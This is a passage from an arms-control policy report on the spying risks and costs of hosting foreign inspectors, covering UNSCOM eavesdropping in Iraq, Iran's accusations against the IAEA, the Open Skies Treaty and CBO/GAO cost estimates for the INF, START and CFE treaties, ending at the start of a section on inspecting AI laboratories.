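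The United States then promoted other measures, such as laboratory safety standards, codes of conduct for scientists and companies, and better tracking of disease, according to an official's testimony in *Senate Governmental Affairs Hearing*. None of these would require a drug company to admit a foreign arms inspector.

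## Accusations of spying in Iraq, Iran and the Open Skies Treaty

The UN's inspections of Iraq in the 1990s are the best-documented case of a government using arms inspectors to spy on their host. Officials had feared the same thing at Magna and Votkinsk, but nobody produced proof there, whereas the United States admitted part of what it did in Iraq. Iraq lied to the inspectors from the start, so it is hard to tell its real complaints about spying from its excuses.

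### Inspectors whom Iraq could not refuse

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Under the ceasefire, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and it could not export oil until it did. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran the commission until 1997, expected a short, technical job, because the embargo was costing Iraq about $30 million a day. He described what happened instead in the Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000).

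Iraq had almost none of the protections that other hosts had negotiated. In its routine inspections at the time, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited only declared sites, gave weeks of notice and let the host reject individual inspectors. UNSCOM chose its own inspectors and could send them anywhere. According to Scott Ritter's memoir in Truthdig, the OSIA officers Tom Brock and Colonel Englund, who had commanded at Votkinsk, modelled UNSCOM's inspections on those of the INF Treaty. That treaty bound both sides, so a government that abused an inspection had to expect the same treatment at home, but Iraq had no inspectors in the United States.

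The commission depended on governments for people and equipment. At least 40 countries besides the United States helped, according to Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekeus. Time reported that many of them lent intelligence and weapons experts, and that Russia sent a senior KGB officer. The United States supplied satellite photographs and a U-2 reconnaissance plane, which flew from Saudi Arabia once or twice a week. Ekeus put its American pilot formally under UN command, partly so that Iraq could not hang him as a spy if it shot him down. The commission told Iraq in advance when and where the plane would enter and leave, but not what it would photograph. Helicopter crews, first German and then Chilean, looked more closely at suspicious places, and about 90 per cent turned out to be innocent.

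This help was open and legal, since the Security Council had asked states to give it. Ekeus tried to stop information from flowing back by making each inspector sign a contract to report only to him. He believed most kept to it, but conceded that some may have talked. But an officer on loan still had a career to return to. Ritter writes that in November 1991 the CIA accused Englund and Brock of being patsies for the Iraqis, because they refused to let the agency turn the commission into a source of intelligence. He says the military recalled Brock at the end of that year and forced him to retire. Ritter's account is partisan, since he was their friend and a long-standing critic of the CIA, but both men were serving American officers and Washington clearly had the power to recall them.

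### How the inspectors began to eavesdrop

In 1991, Ekeus's first chemical weapons team found the ashes of freshly burned documents at a production site. At another site that summer, guards kept inspectors at the gate while trucks drove out the back. Two inspectors saw the convoy from a water tower, and when the team chased it, the Iraqis fired shots. Ekeus also knew that Iraq was recording what his staff said in Baghdad, and he decided to listen to the Iraqis in return.

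In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected and described how Iraq hid its weapons material. The units in charge of hiding it, the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, also guarded Saddam and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened in to find weapons would therefore also learn how to find him.

Ritter, by then an UNSCOM inspector, went to Israel and asked its intelligence service for commercial radio scanners and recorders. Ekeus approved what he called "special collection missions" in 1996. The operation worked as follows, according to a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*

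1. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and recorded the security units' coded traffic.
2. They took the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.
3. The analysts decoded and translated them.
4. The commission studied the results to learn how Iraq moved and hid things.

The recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material, but the inspectors always learned of these too late to act. The commission also had to trust the governments that did the decoding. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* reports that Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA in a September 1996 memo that the commission had not received the data from three missions. Ritter told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that if his team found anything about Hussein's personal safety, "we would dump it", but the foreign analysts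 who had decoded the recordings had no reason to do the same.

### The American takeover and the hidden antennas

In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping. American agents came to Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and hid automatic receivers inside ordinary-looking objects, according to Time. The receivers sent intercepted signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, in Maryland. Washington let only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the results. It gave them what it considered relevant to banned weapons, often as partial transcripts, and withheld the rest.

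Ritter said Washington had bullied Britain and Israel into pulling out. American officials said Ekeus and Butler feared for the lives of inspectors whom the Iraqis might catch with a scanner. Time added that British analysts were tired of listening to thousands of hours of conversation, 99 per cent of it useless. These explanations could all be true, but in any case the commission could no longer check what it was getting. Some of its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans let them visit the NSA to look at the raw material.

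A more serious accusation followed on 2 March 1999, when the Washington Post reported an operation that UNSCOM had not known about. In 1996 the commission had installed radio equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi factories to its Baghdad office. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the American technicians who installed it were intelligence officers, and they hid antennas in it that could pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer pointed out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the operation had nothing to do with banned weapons. Ekeus, Butler and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, denied knowing of it.

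| Activity | Who controlled it | Did UNSCOM know? | Who received the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 flights | UNSCOM, with an American plane and pilot | yes | UNSCOM, and presumably the United States |
| Portable scanners, 1996–97 | UNSCOM | yes | foreign analysts first, then UNSCOM in part |
| Automatic receivers, from March 1998 | the United States | its chairman and deputy did | the United States, which passed on a selection |
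| Antennas in the camera system, from 1996 | the United States | reportedly not | the United States |

### What Washington and the UN replied

American officials denied using the inspections for their own purposes until early January 1999. They then confirmed that they had installed listening equipment and kept some of the results, but called this a by-product of helping the UN commission (UNSCOM). They blamed Iraq for assigning the same units to guard both the weapons and the president, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. A White House aide told Time, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq." A senior intelligence official asked whether Americans who overheard something interesting were supposed to put their fingers in their ears.

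The by-product argument is reasonable for the portable scanners, since nobody could have listened for evidence of weapons without also hearing the bodyguards. It is weaker for the automatic receivers, because Washington alone decided what to keep. It does not cover the hidden antennas. The White House refused to say whether it had kept the commission uninformed. Its spokesman said only that no intelligence "gathered to support UNSCOM" had been used in efforts to overthrow Hussein, which did not rule out the use of intelligence gathered for another purpose.

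Butler denied that he had handed an intelligence operation to the Americans or helped any state to spy. Annan's advisers told the Washington Post anonymously that he had convincing evidence against UNSCOM. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999), Annan rejected this account of his state of mind, and his spokesman said he had no evidence of any kind. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, cited sources who said that Annan's staff wanted to be rid of Butler, whom Russia and China disliked. The advisers therefore had a motive to exaggerate. Their motive matters little for the claims about the receivers, which American officials confirmed, but the claims about the antennas rest on unnamed officials and on documents that the newspaper did not publish.

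The reports also conflicted over details. An article posted by the Federation of American Scientists (1999) noted that the New York Times had described a single CIA spy with one device, while Time described several agents from the Pentagon's DIA. The article added that other countries, notably France and Russia, had used inspectors as spies too.

Ekeus's view hardened over time. In 2000 he said he did not know whether anyone had run an undercover operation inside the commission, but that if so it was "stupid beyond belief", because it gave UNSCOM's enemies a weapon. According to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002), he later told Swedish radio that the Americans had wanted to know how Iraq's security services worked and where Hussein was, which could be useful "if one were to target him personally". He said Russia and others had also tried to manipulate the inspections. Ekeus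 is a more credible witness than most because he had led the commission for six years and had no obvious reason to help Baghdad.

Nobody has shown how much the spying harmed Iraq. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days. They hit the headquarters of the Special Security Organization and the home of the man who ran weapons concealment and Hussein's protection. Lynch could not establish whether the intercepts had helped choose these targets. American officials told Time that the devices had recorded details of possible targets but had helped only moderately, since the United States was watching Iraq in many other ways.

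### Iraq's reasons to obstruct

Iraq blocked inspectors in the summer of 1991, almost five years before anyone in UNSCOM carried a scanner. For years it denied ever having had a biological weapons programme, until inspectors and defectors proved otherwise. In 1995 it smuggled in missile guidance parts from Russia and threw them into the Tigris. Spying cannot have caused the early deception. According to Ritter, Englund thought Iraq cheated partly because it did not trust the inspectors, but Iraq's main aim in 1991 was plainly to keep weapons or the means to make them.

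By 1998, Iraq's motives for obstructing inspectors had probably shifted from hiding weapons toward protecting Hussein. After invading Iraq in 2003, the United States sent investigators, led by Duelfer, who found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq therefore had far fewer weapons to hide in 1998 than the inspectors thought, while Hussein had good reason to hide his movements from the United States, which wanted him out of power. An Iraqi guard who turned inspectors away from a palace might have been protecting documents, the president or both. The inspectors could not tell which, and most assumed he was hiding weapons.

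### Four years without inspectors

Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August 1998 and the remaining monitoring on 31 October, months before newspapers exposed the eavesdropping. UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the December bombing, and Baghdad refused to let them back, according to IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999). The revelations did not end the inspections, but they made them harder to restart. An Iraqi ambassador said the revelations proved to the world that "Iraq's grievances were justified", according to The Irish Times's *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term.

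A UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and use their powers only to carry out Security Council resolutions. UNSCOM's successor, founded in December 1999, employed its staff directly. Edwards quotes a Guardian article that called this an attempt to answer Iraq's complaints about spies. According to the Arms Control Association's *Shifting Priorities*, the United States wanted Ekeus to lead the new body, but other Security Council members would not accept him, and they settled on Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA.

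These reforms did not persuade the Iraqi government. In September 2002 its UN ambassador sent the Secretary-General the Swedish interview as proof that the Americans had planted spies among the inspectors (Aldouri 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*). ZNetwork's *The Missing Dossier* quotes Ritter's prediction that Iraq would never trust an inspection system that intelligence services had already infiltrated. Iraq admitted the new inspectors that November, but only under threat of invasion. It had gone almost four years without any UNSCOM inspectors, and in that time the American government grew more convinced that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons, though none existed.

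### Iran's charges against the IAEA

Iranian officials make a similar accusation against the IAEA, but there is far less public evidence for it. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined. Within two weeks Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, accusing it of giving Israel and the United States intelligence that helped them attack, according to Iran International, an opposition broadcaster in London.

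Iran International reported that Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of the parliament's security committee, said body searches kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reports that an adviser to the speaker of parliament claimed Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists. The hardline newspaper Kayhan linked Grossi to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and called for his execution. Iran also published documents that supposedly proved he took orders from Israel. Most were the personal letters of Israel's envoy to the agency and did not appear to deal directly with Grossi, Ynetnews observed in *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*.

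| Accusation | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Inspectors hid microchips in their shoes | a lawmaker's word; no known device or test result |
| Grossi gave Israel scientists' names | none known |
| Grossi followed Israel's orders | letters that do not show it |
| The agency gave governments information useful for an attack | some, through its official reports |

Nabavian also asked how the world had learned of the enrichment plant at Natanz, and suggested that the agency was one of the sources. The dates do not support this, because an Iranian exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002 and the agency's inspectors first saw it the following February. The Security Council had publicly named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the best known of the scientists, in a 2007 sanctions list, thirteen years before assassins killed him. Israel has also obtained such information on its own, as in 2018, when its agents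 stole much of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran.

The last accusation in the table is stronger than it looks, although it could be true without any spying. The agency regularly reports to the 35 states on its board, including the United States, how much uranium Iran has, how enriched it is and what equipment runs at which site. The reports usually reach the press within hours. An air force planning a raid would want this information. Iran accepted such reporting when it accepted inspections, but it did so to reassure other states and would hardly have agreed to help them choose targets.

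The agency's agreement with Iran obliges it to protect secrets its inspectors learn. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi did not directly answer Kayhan's charges and said his priority was to get inspectors back to the nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats against him. The Jerusalem Post also noted that the Americans and Israelis had sometimes thought him too soft on Iran, which counts against the idea that he worked for them.

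Iran also spied on the agency. Before the war it had obtained confidential agency papers, an act Grossi called "bad", according to a press report listed in the online encyclopedia article *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*. Later that year Iran released more leaked data and claimed that Israel had been monitoring the agency, as Channel 8 reported in *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. If that claim is true, Iran's secrets could have reached Israel without any inspector's help, so an agency's poor computer security may be as dangerous to a host as dishonesty.

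### Access to the bombed sites

Under the 2025 law, every inspection needed the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, and the agency had to guarantee the security of nuclear sites, which no inspectorate can do. Iran barred Grossi in July. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called Grossi's wish to see the bombed sites "malign in intent", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran escalates standoff with UN nuclear watchdog*. Inspectors returned to the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr in August, and Grossi and Iran reached a limited agreement in Cairo in September. Iran dropped the agreement in November after the agency's board criticised Iran again.

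A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were again among the targets. When the United States and Iran signed an interim deal in June, Grossi said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but an Iranian diplomat said visits would happen only after a final deal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That September Iran told the agency that routine inspections under continuing attack were "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to Iranian state television's Press TV in *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026). The board then referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Diplomats saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

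Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. On 19 November Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, as Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). By then the IAEA had been shut out of the bombed sites for seventeen months.

Iran has an obvious motive to keep inspectors out, since they want to account for its stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium. But the war has also given it a better security argument than the accusation about microchips in shoes. An inspector who reports that a tunnel is intact, or that the uranium is still inside, tells the attackers whether their bombs worked and where to aim next. Even an honest inspector would have to report this, because the agency needs to know it. Escorts and covers don't help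 the host protect facts that the inspectors came to check.

### Observation flights under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty revived Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to Khrushchev. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, lists 27 countries that signed it in March 1992. The treaty took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members, including the United States and Russia. Each could fly unarmed aircraft over any part of another's territory, up to a yearly quota, and the host could not close an area to protect its secrets.

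The host had other safeguards. It received at least 72 hours' notice of the team's arrival and saw the flight plan a day before take-off, so it could move sensitive equipment indoors. Its specialists inspected the aircraft and cameras before the flight, and its representatives flew on board to check that the crew kept to the route and used only approved sensors. The host could also insist on supplying the plane. The cameras could show details no smaller than about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. The host received a copy of every image, and any other treaty member could buy one.

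American officials accepted these rules for years but began to worry as Russia replaced film with digital cameras, whose images are easier to process and combine. In 2016 Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the head of the DIA, told Congress that the flights gave Russia valuable basic intelligence on American bases, ports and critical infrastructure. In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Moscow appeared to be using the images to plan precision strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe. The government published no evidence of such plans, and it did not say that Russia had broken the treaty by taking the pictures, since the treaty allowed photographing ports.

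Supporters of the treaty answered that Russia could learn as much elsewhere. It had its own spy satellites, and by 2015 American companies were selling satellite images about as sharp as those the treaty allowed. This argument is strong for power stations and ports, because they cannot move and a satellite can photograph them on any clear day. It is weaker for other targets, because an aircraft can fly beneath cloud and follow a railway or pipeline for hundreds of kilometres, and Russia had fewer good satellites than the United States did. Still, the United States knew each flight's route in advance and received the same pictures, so it could see exactly what Russia had learned, which it cannot do with Russian satellites.

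The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing both the fear of spying and Russian violations, including limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's border. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to share their images with Washington. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left in December 2021. American aircraft had flown over Russia far more often than Russian aircraft had flown over the United States. European members with few satellites of their own also lost their flights over Russia.

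Probably no one can say whether the United States gained or lost more secrets through the treaty. Krass doubted that anyone in government had made such a comparison for inspections in general, because the risks and benefits cannot be measured in the same units. For Open Skies, officials could at least have compared the Russian photographs with commercial satellite images and listed what only the photographs showed, but if they did, they never published the list.

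### Inspectors from a rival and inspectors from the UN

A host knows whom a rival's inspectors work for and can plan accordingly, as both sides did at Magna and Votkinsk. An inspector on loan to the UN may be loyal to the UN, to a government or to both, and the host has to guess which. The host also cannot easily punish a government that uses such an inspector to spy. The Soviet Union could have searched American equipment more strictly at Votkinsk if it had caught the Americans cheating, but Iraq could only obstruct the whole commission, including the many inspectors who were doing their jobs.

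An international body also spreads what it learns more widely. A secret lost at Magna would have gone to Moscow, whereas UNSCOM's recordings went to analysts in three countries. But a mixed team is harder for one government to control, and members from other countries may notice and object. Ekeus relied on this when he insisted that the listening be multinational. This safeguard worked until one country, which had much better equipment than the others, took over the listening.

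Having the UN employ inspectors directly solves only part of the problem. The IAEA already employed its own inspectors in 2025, and Iran accused them of spying anyway. An inspectorate that looks for undeclared sites will also still need satellite images and tips from governments, because it has no spies or satellites of its own. Receiving this information is less dangerous to an honest host than passing information to governments, though a government that supplies a tip can still learn something from where the inspectors go next.

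Equipment is easier to control. UNSCOM brought its equipment into Iraq without the kind of host inspection that the INF Treaty had required, and the hidden antennas reportedly worked inside its camera system for up to three years. UNSCOM could hardly have let Iraq take the cameras apart, because Iraq would have looked for ways to fool them. But it could have asked engineers from several countries to inspect any equipment that a single government supplied, before and after installation.

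## Forecast and recorded costs of hosting inspections

Governments left much better records of what inspections cost than of what inspectors learned. But most of these records combine the costs of receiving foreign inspectors, sending inspectors abroad and destroying weapons. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) listed these costs separately in its 1990 forecasts. The totals below add up its figures and leave out research, planning and management.

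| Forecast US cost, millions of 1990 dollars | INF Treaty | START |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting, one-time | 115–165 | 70–400 |
| Inspecting abroad, one-time | 75–105 | 25–175 |
| Destroying American weapons | 55–135 | 260–1,090 |
| Hosting, each year | 21–40 | 61–285 |
| Inspecting abroad, each year | 11–22 | 28–82 |

On these forecasts, the United States would spend about twice as much each year on hosting inspections as on conducting them under the INF Treaty, and two to three and a half times as much under START. Destroying weapons would account for about 60 per cent of START's one-time costs, so nobody can judge the cost of hosting from the treaty's total cost.

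### Why hosting usually costs more than inspecting

CBO expected the INF visits to cost $1–10 million a year to host but only $1–2 million a year to conduct, although both sides had the same quota. Its staff and travel estimates for a short-notice visit were similar in both directions, at $18,000 to $115,000 when Soviet inspectors came to an American base and $22,000 to $115,000 when Americans went to a Warsaw Pact base. The extra hosting cost presumably covered disruption, which sending ten inspectors abroad would not cause at home. CBO put the cost of disruption at up to $1 million for a base and between $100,000 and $5 million for a factory, including compensation to private owners for lost output.

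Preparation adds to the difference in cost between hosting and inspecting, because inspectors prepare only for the few sites they choose, while the host, not knowing which ones they will pick, has to prepare every listed site. Krass, a physicist who studied treaty costs at Stanford, also wrote that hosting generally costs more because of the effort needed to protect secrets. His source was a contractor with long experience of American treaty compliance, rather than financial accounts.

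Open Skies flights were an exception. According to estimates Krass collected, an American flight over another country would cost $100,000 to $150,000 for the aircraft alone, while hosting a foreign flight would cost the United States only about $25,000 in unrecoverable costs. That sum would cover ground support, security for the aircraft, an escort team and checks on how the visitors processed their images. It excluded the cost of hiding equipment along the route, which Krass called unpredictable. One flight can pass over dozens of bases, and each would have paid for its own precautions.

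### Why a permanent post costs more than visits

CBO counted $810,000 to $1.41 million in staff and travel costs for each three-week rotation of resident inspectors in the United States, or about $12 million to $21 million a year at roughly fifteen rotations. The daily cost per inspector was not much higher for residents than for short-term visitors. It was roughly $1,300 to $2,200 for thirty residents staying 21 days and about $900 to $1,600 for ten visitors staying two to seven days. A permanent post is expensive mainly because the host has to provide escorts, interpreters and security staff all year.

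A factory with inspectors at its gate for thirteen years needs more lasting protection than a base that hosts short visits. The base can postpone a sensitive test until the inspectors leave, but the factory has to keep operating. That is why the government reportedly spent about $100 million on communications security around Magna, and nothing comparable for the short visits.

American officials faced a similar problem at the Nevada Test Site. In 1990 the two governments agreed on rules for measuring each other's larger underground nuclear tests, using a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. Inspectors might have had to spend ten weeks at the site before each test, so five or six large tests a year would have kept them there almost continuously. According to Krass, American military and weapons agencies worried about letting Soviet inspectors so close to the device, and effective counterintelligence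 would have added significantly to the cost. Both countries then stopped testing. With no tests to inspect, OSIA was spending only about $4 million a year by 1995 to stay ready, far less than the $50–100 million a year that CBO had forecast for carrying out the testing treaties.

### The INF Treaty: forecasts and later figures

Krass compared CBO's forecasts for the INF Treaty with later figures from the General Accounting Office (GAO) and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon. He concluded that inspection had "consistently proved to be cheaper than predicted".

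| US cost, millions of dollars | CBO, 1990 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Both resident posts, each year | 30–50 | 12.4 (GAO, 1991) |
| American short visits abroad, 1991–2001 | 10–20 | 7.5 (GAO, 1991) |
| Monitoring over the treaty's thirteen years | 641–1,216 | 490 (IDA, 1992) |

The first row is good evidence that the government's recorded spending on hosting was lower than expected. GAO's figure of $12.4 million, in 1989 dollars, combines Magna, where the Americans were hosts, and Votkinsk, where they were inspectors. Even if all of it had gone to Magna, it would have been well below the $20–30 million a year that CBO forecast for hosting there.

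However, CBO and GAO counted different costs. CBO included the time of existing government staff, so it warned that the addition to the federal budget would probably be smaller than its estimate. GAO's 1991 report on the treaty left out the salaries of full-time military staff, some full-time civilians and everyone on temporary assignment. At CBO's rates, American staff at Magna would cost $11–19 million a year. Adding all of that to GAO's figure gives about $24–31 million for the two posts, which barely reaches the bottom of CBO's range. This total is too high, because GAO had already counted some of these people, such as contractors. The posts therefore probably cost less than CBO expected, but the missing salaries could explain much of the difference.

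The second row covers inspections abroad. GAO expected each visit to cost $60,000, or $7.5 million for the 125 more American visits the treaty allowed from mid-1991. At CBO's per-visit costs, those visits would have cost between $2.8 million and $14.4 million, so the forecast was better than it looks. The apparent overestimate seems to arise because CBO rounded its yearly figure up to $1–2 million.

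In the lifetime comparison, Krass's range for CBO matches the sum of CBO's estimates for thirteen years of yearly costs, setting up both posts and the first round of inspections at American bases. It leaves out research and the destruction of weapons. With those included, CBO's own lifetime total was $775–1,550 million. IDA's $490 million was also a forecast rather than a record of what the government had paid, since the treaty's inspections still had nine years to run when IDA published it in 1992, but it was better informed than CBO's.

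### Conventional forces and chemical weapons

The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. Krass converted CBO's forecast into $35–178 million a year by spreading one-time costs over ten years. GAO's *Conventional Arms Control* (1993) estimated that the first three years would cost more than $134 million, or about $45 million a year, including the cost of destroying American equipment. Inspection and escort work made up only $10.4 million of the $36.2 million GAO projected for 1994.

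CFE spending was near the bottom of CBO's forecast range. Krass's summary lists $35 million a year plus $27 million in one-time costs, slightly more than CBO's lowest estimate. He expected the treaty to end up cheaper than that estimate, partly because OSIA attributed only $8.6 million of its 1994 spending to the treaty, but that figure excludes other agencies' expenses.

Hosting CFE inspections was unusually easy for the United States. The only American sites the treaty covered were bases in Europe, so no factory or laboratory on American soil had to prepare for inspectors. American inspectors were all soldiers, whose salaries did not count as inspection costs. The low U.S. figures are therefore a poor guide to what a country with weapons plants inside the treaty area would pay.

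For chemical weapons, by contrast, the later estimate was higher than the forecast. CBO's forecast for the 1990 agreement with the Soviet Union works out to about $20–92 million a year, but in 1994 GAO projected an average of $120 million a year for the rest of the decade. Krass acknowledged this in a note as an exception to his rule. The comparison is imperfect, because GAO's figure included money for the international inspectorate and aid to Russia. Neither figure covers private companies' costs. The first seven American chemical companies to host international inspectors mostly reported lower costs than industry witnesses had predicted.

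### START's shrinking estimates

Three cost forecasts for START differ by up to a factor of ten. Krass made them comparable by spreading each over the treaty's fifteen years.

| Forecast | Millions of dollars a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, 1990 | 127–512 | destruction, hosting and inspecting, with four or five resident posts in each country |
| Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1992 | 100–200 | one-time expenses, presumably including destruction, and inspections |
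| IDA, 1992 | 51 | verification only |

Without the destruction of American weapons, CBO's forecast is still $110–439 million a year, at least twice IDA's figure of $51 million. The treaty had also changed between the first American draft and the final text. The number of resident posts fell from five to one, and special access visits replaced a broader right to inspect suspicious sites. Krass notes that cost was an important reason for both changes. If CBO had assumed one post instead of five, its forecast without destruction would have been roughly $40–250 million a year, a range that includes IDA's figure.

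The estimates may therefore have dropped mainly because negotiators removed the most expensive inspections. This matters for Krass's finding because a high forecast can help produce a cheaper treaty, which then makes the forecast look wrong. START's first inspections began in March 1995, too late for Krass to use recorded costs, and no government seems to have published their total cost since.

James Miller, a Pentagon policy official, told the Senate in 2011 that implementing New START would cost the Defense Department between $880.5 million and $1,169 million over ten years, or about $88–117 million a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Quote of the Day* (2012). Miller called the estimate tentative, because the Pentagon had not yet decided how to eliminate missile silos or convert bombers and submarine launchers. He did not say how much of the money was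 for hosting Russian inspectors. Even complete spending records would now be hard to compare with the forecast, because inspections stopped in March 2020.

### What the lower figures leave out

Besides salaries, GAO identified several costs of the INF Treaty that its totals did not include. Krass lists them:

- the FBI's counterintelligence work;
- some of the preparation for Soviet inspections at American bases overseas;
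- staff from other agencies who accompanied inspections;
- officials on the committees that judged compliance and negotiated with the Soviets;
- State Department support for OSIA in foreign countries.

Much of this work was security. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 that the escort teams that met Soviet inspectors included counterintelligence officers. Such officers were expensive to train and had other work to do. If one spent a month preparing a missile base for visitors, the country lost a month of that other work, but no treaty budget had to show the loss.

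Krass thought hidden costs would typically add only a few per cent, but his own notes suggest more. Gregory Govan, a former director of OSIA, said the agency had a budget of under $100 million, plus about $30 million worth of military staff whose salaries it did not pay. Those salaries add at least 30 per cent, not counting the cost of FBI agents or base security officers.

By a rough estimate, omitted costs could explain why IDA's lifetime figure for the INF Treaty is $151 million below the bottom of the CBO range that Krass used. IDA may have left out the communications work around Magna, and including it would reduce the gap to $51 million. Omitted salaries and FBI work of about $4 million a year would then close it. Actual costs would still have been far below the top of the range, so CBO's higher forecasts look excessive.

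Krass's finding therefore holds up fairly well for the direct running costs of INF inspections. Security costs may also have been lower than expected, but this cannot be confirmed because the later published figures leave out most of them. The only large security cost with a published figure, at Magna, was about eight times GAO's estimate of the annual cost of both resident posts.

By the middle of 1989, some American officials had told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that hosting Soviet inspectors had been uncomfortable. One predicted that negotiators in the START talks would pay more attention to the "Red-on-Blue dimension", including the cost of protecting American secrets. CBO allowed for more communications work in its START forecast because several of the American plants that might receive resident inspectors were near sensitive communications facilities.

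### Costs against savings

Hosting is cheap compared with the military spending that the treaties were expected to save, even with generous allowances for hidden costs. CBO estimated that START and CFE would eventually reduce American defence spending by at least $9 billion a year from its 1990 level. Its highest forecasts for hosting under the two treaties total about $335 million a year after the initial preparations, less than 4 per cent of the estimated savings.

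The savings are uncertain, however. CBO acknowledged that the Soviet threat was already shrinking, so the United States might have made some or all of the cuts without any treaty. It still thought treaties were probably necessary for some of the cuts, because Moscow was unlikely to destroy its largest missiles or thousands of tanks voluntarily. Estimates of the INF Treaty's savings also differed widely. CBO told the Senate in 1988 that they could reach $1.1 billion a year. After Senator Jesse Helms challenged this figure, GAO estimated $219 million for 1988 and $240 million for 1989.

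Hosting costs also come early. CBO expected treaties to add to net spending for the first year or so, and thought agencies might have to build fences and housing before Congress had voted any money for them. GAO's 1991 report recommended recruiting inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty took effect. Waiting for Senate approval before spending anything saves money if the treaty fails, but may leave bases unprepared for the first inspectors.

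### The missing account of secrets gained and lost

None of these sums includes the value of secrets that inspectors took home, or of what American inspectors learned abroad. In a second report on verification, published in 1991, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) said that net assessments of the sensitive information gained and lost through inspections were difficult to get. OTA thought that someone in the government might have made a rigorous comparison, but it had not seen one and most of Congress was unlikely to see one. Krass doubted that such a comparison existed.

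Part of the difficulty is that different people assess the losses and the gains. OTA pointed out that negotiators and the managers of inspected sites count possible losses as a cost, while intelligence officials may be the only ones who assess the gains. A factory manager in Utah had good reason to worry about Soviet inspectors but could not know what Americans were learning in Votkinsk. Intelligence agencies could not publish their gains without showing the other side what to hide.

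The losses are even harder to measure. A host can count the secrets it exposes, as in the 1967 field test, but the damage also depends on how many the inspectors noticed, whether the rival government already knew them, and what it could do with them, most of which only that government knows.

A host cannot tell whether it is spending the right amount on protection without estimating how much the spending reduces the chance of a loss and how much damage the loss would do. If it spends $100 million to reduce the chance of losing a secret from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, the spending is worthwhile only if the loss would do at least $1 billion of damage. American officials knew roughly what the communications work in Utah cost, but no published estimate gives the chance of a loss there or the damage it would have done.

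The Office of Technology Assessment expected secrecy to keep the security costs of hosting inspectors from playing a large part in the Senate's debates on arms treaties. Senators could ask the Congressional Budget Office what an inspection would cost in dollars, but no office could give them a comparable estimate of the secrets it might expose.

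## Whether AI developers could host rival inspectors

No treaty yet lets one state's inspectors into another state's AI laboratories, and governments have only begun to discuss the subject. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). If such talks ever led to limits on AI, an American or Chinese developer might have to host the other country's inspectors, as Hercules hosted Soviet inspectors in Utah.

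### What inspectors would check

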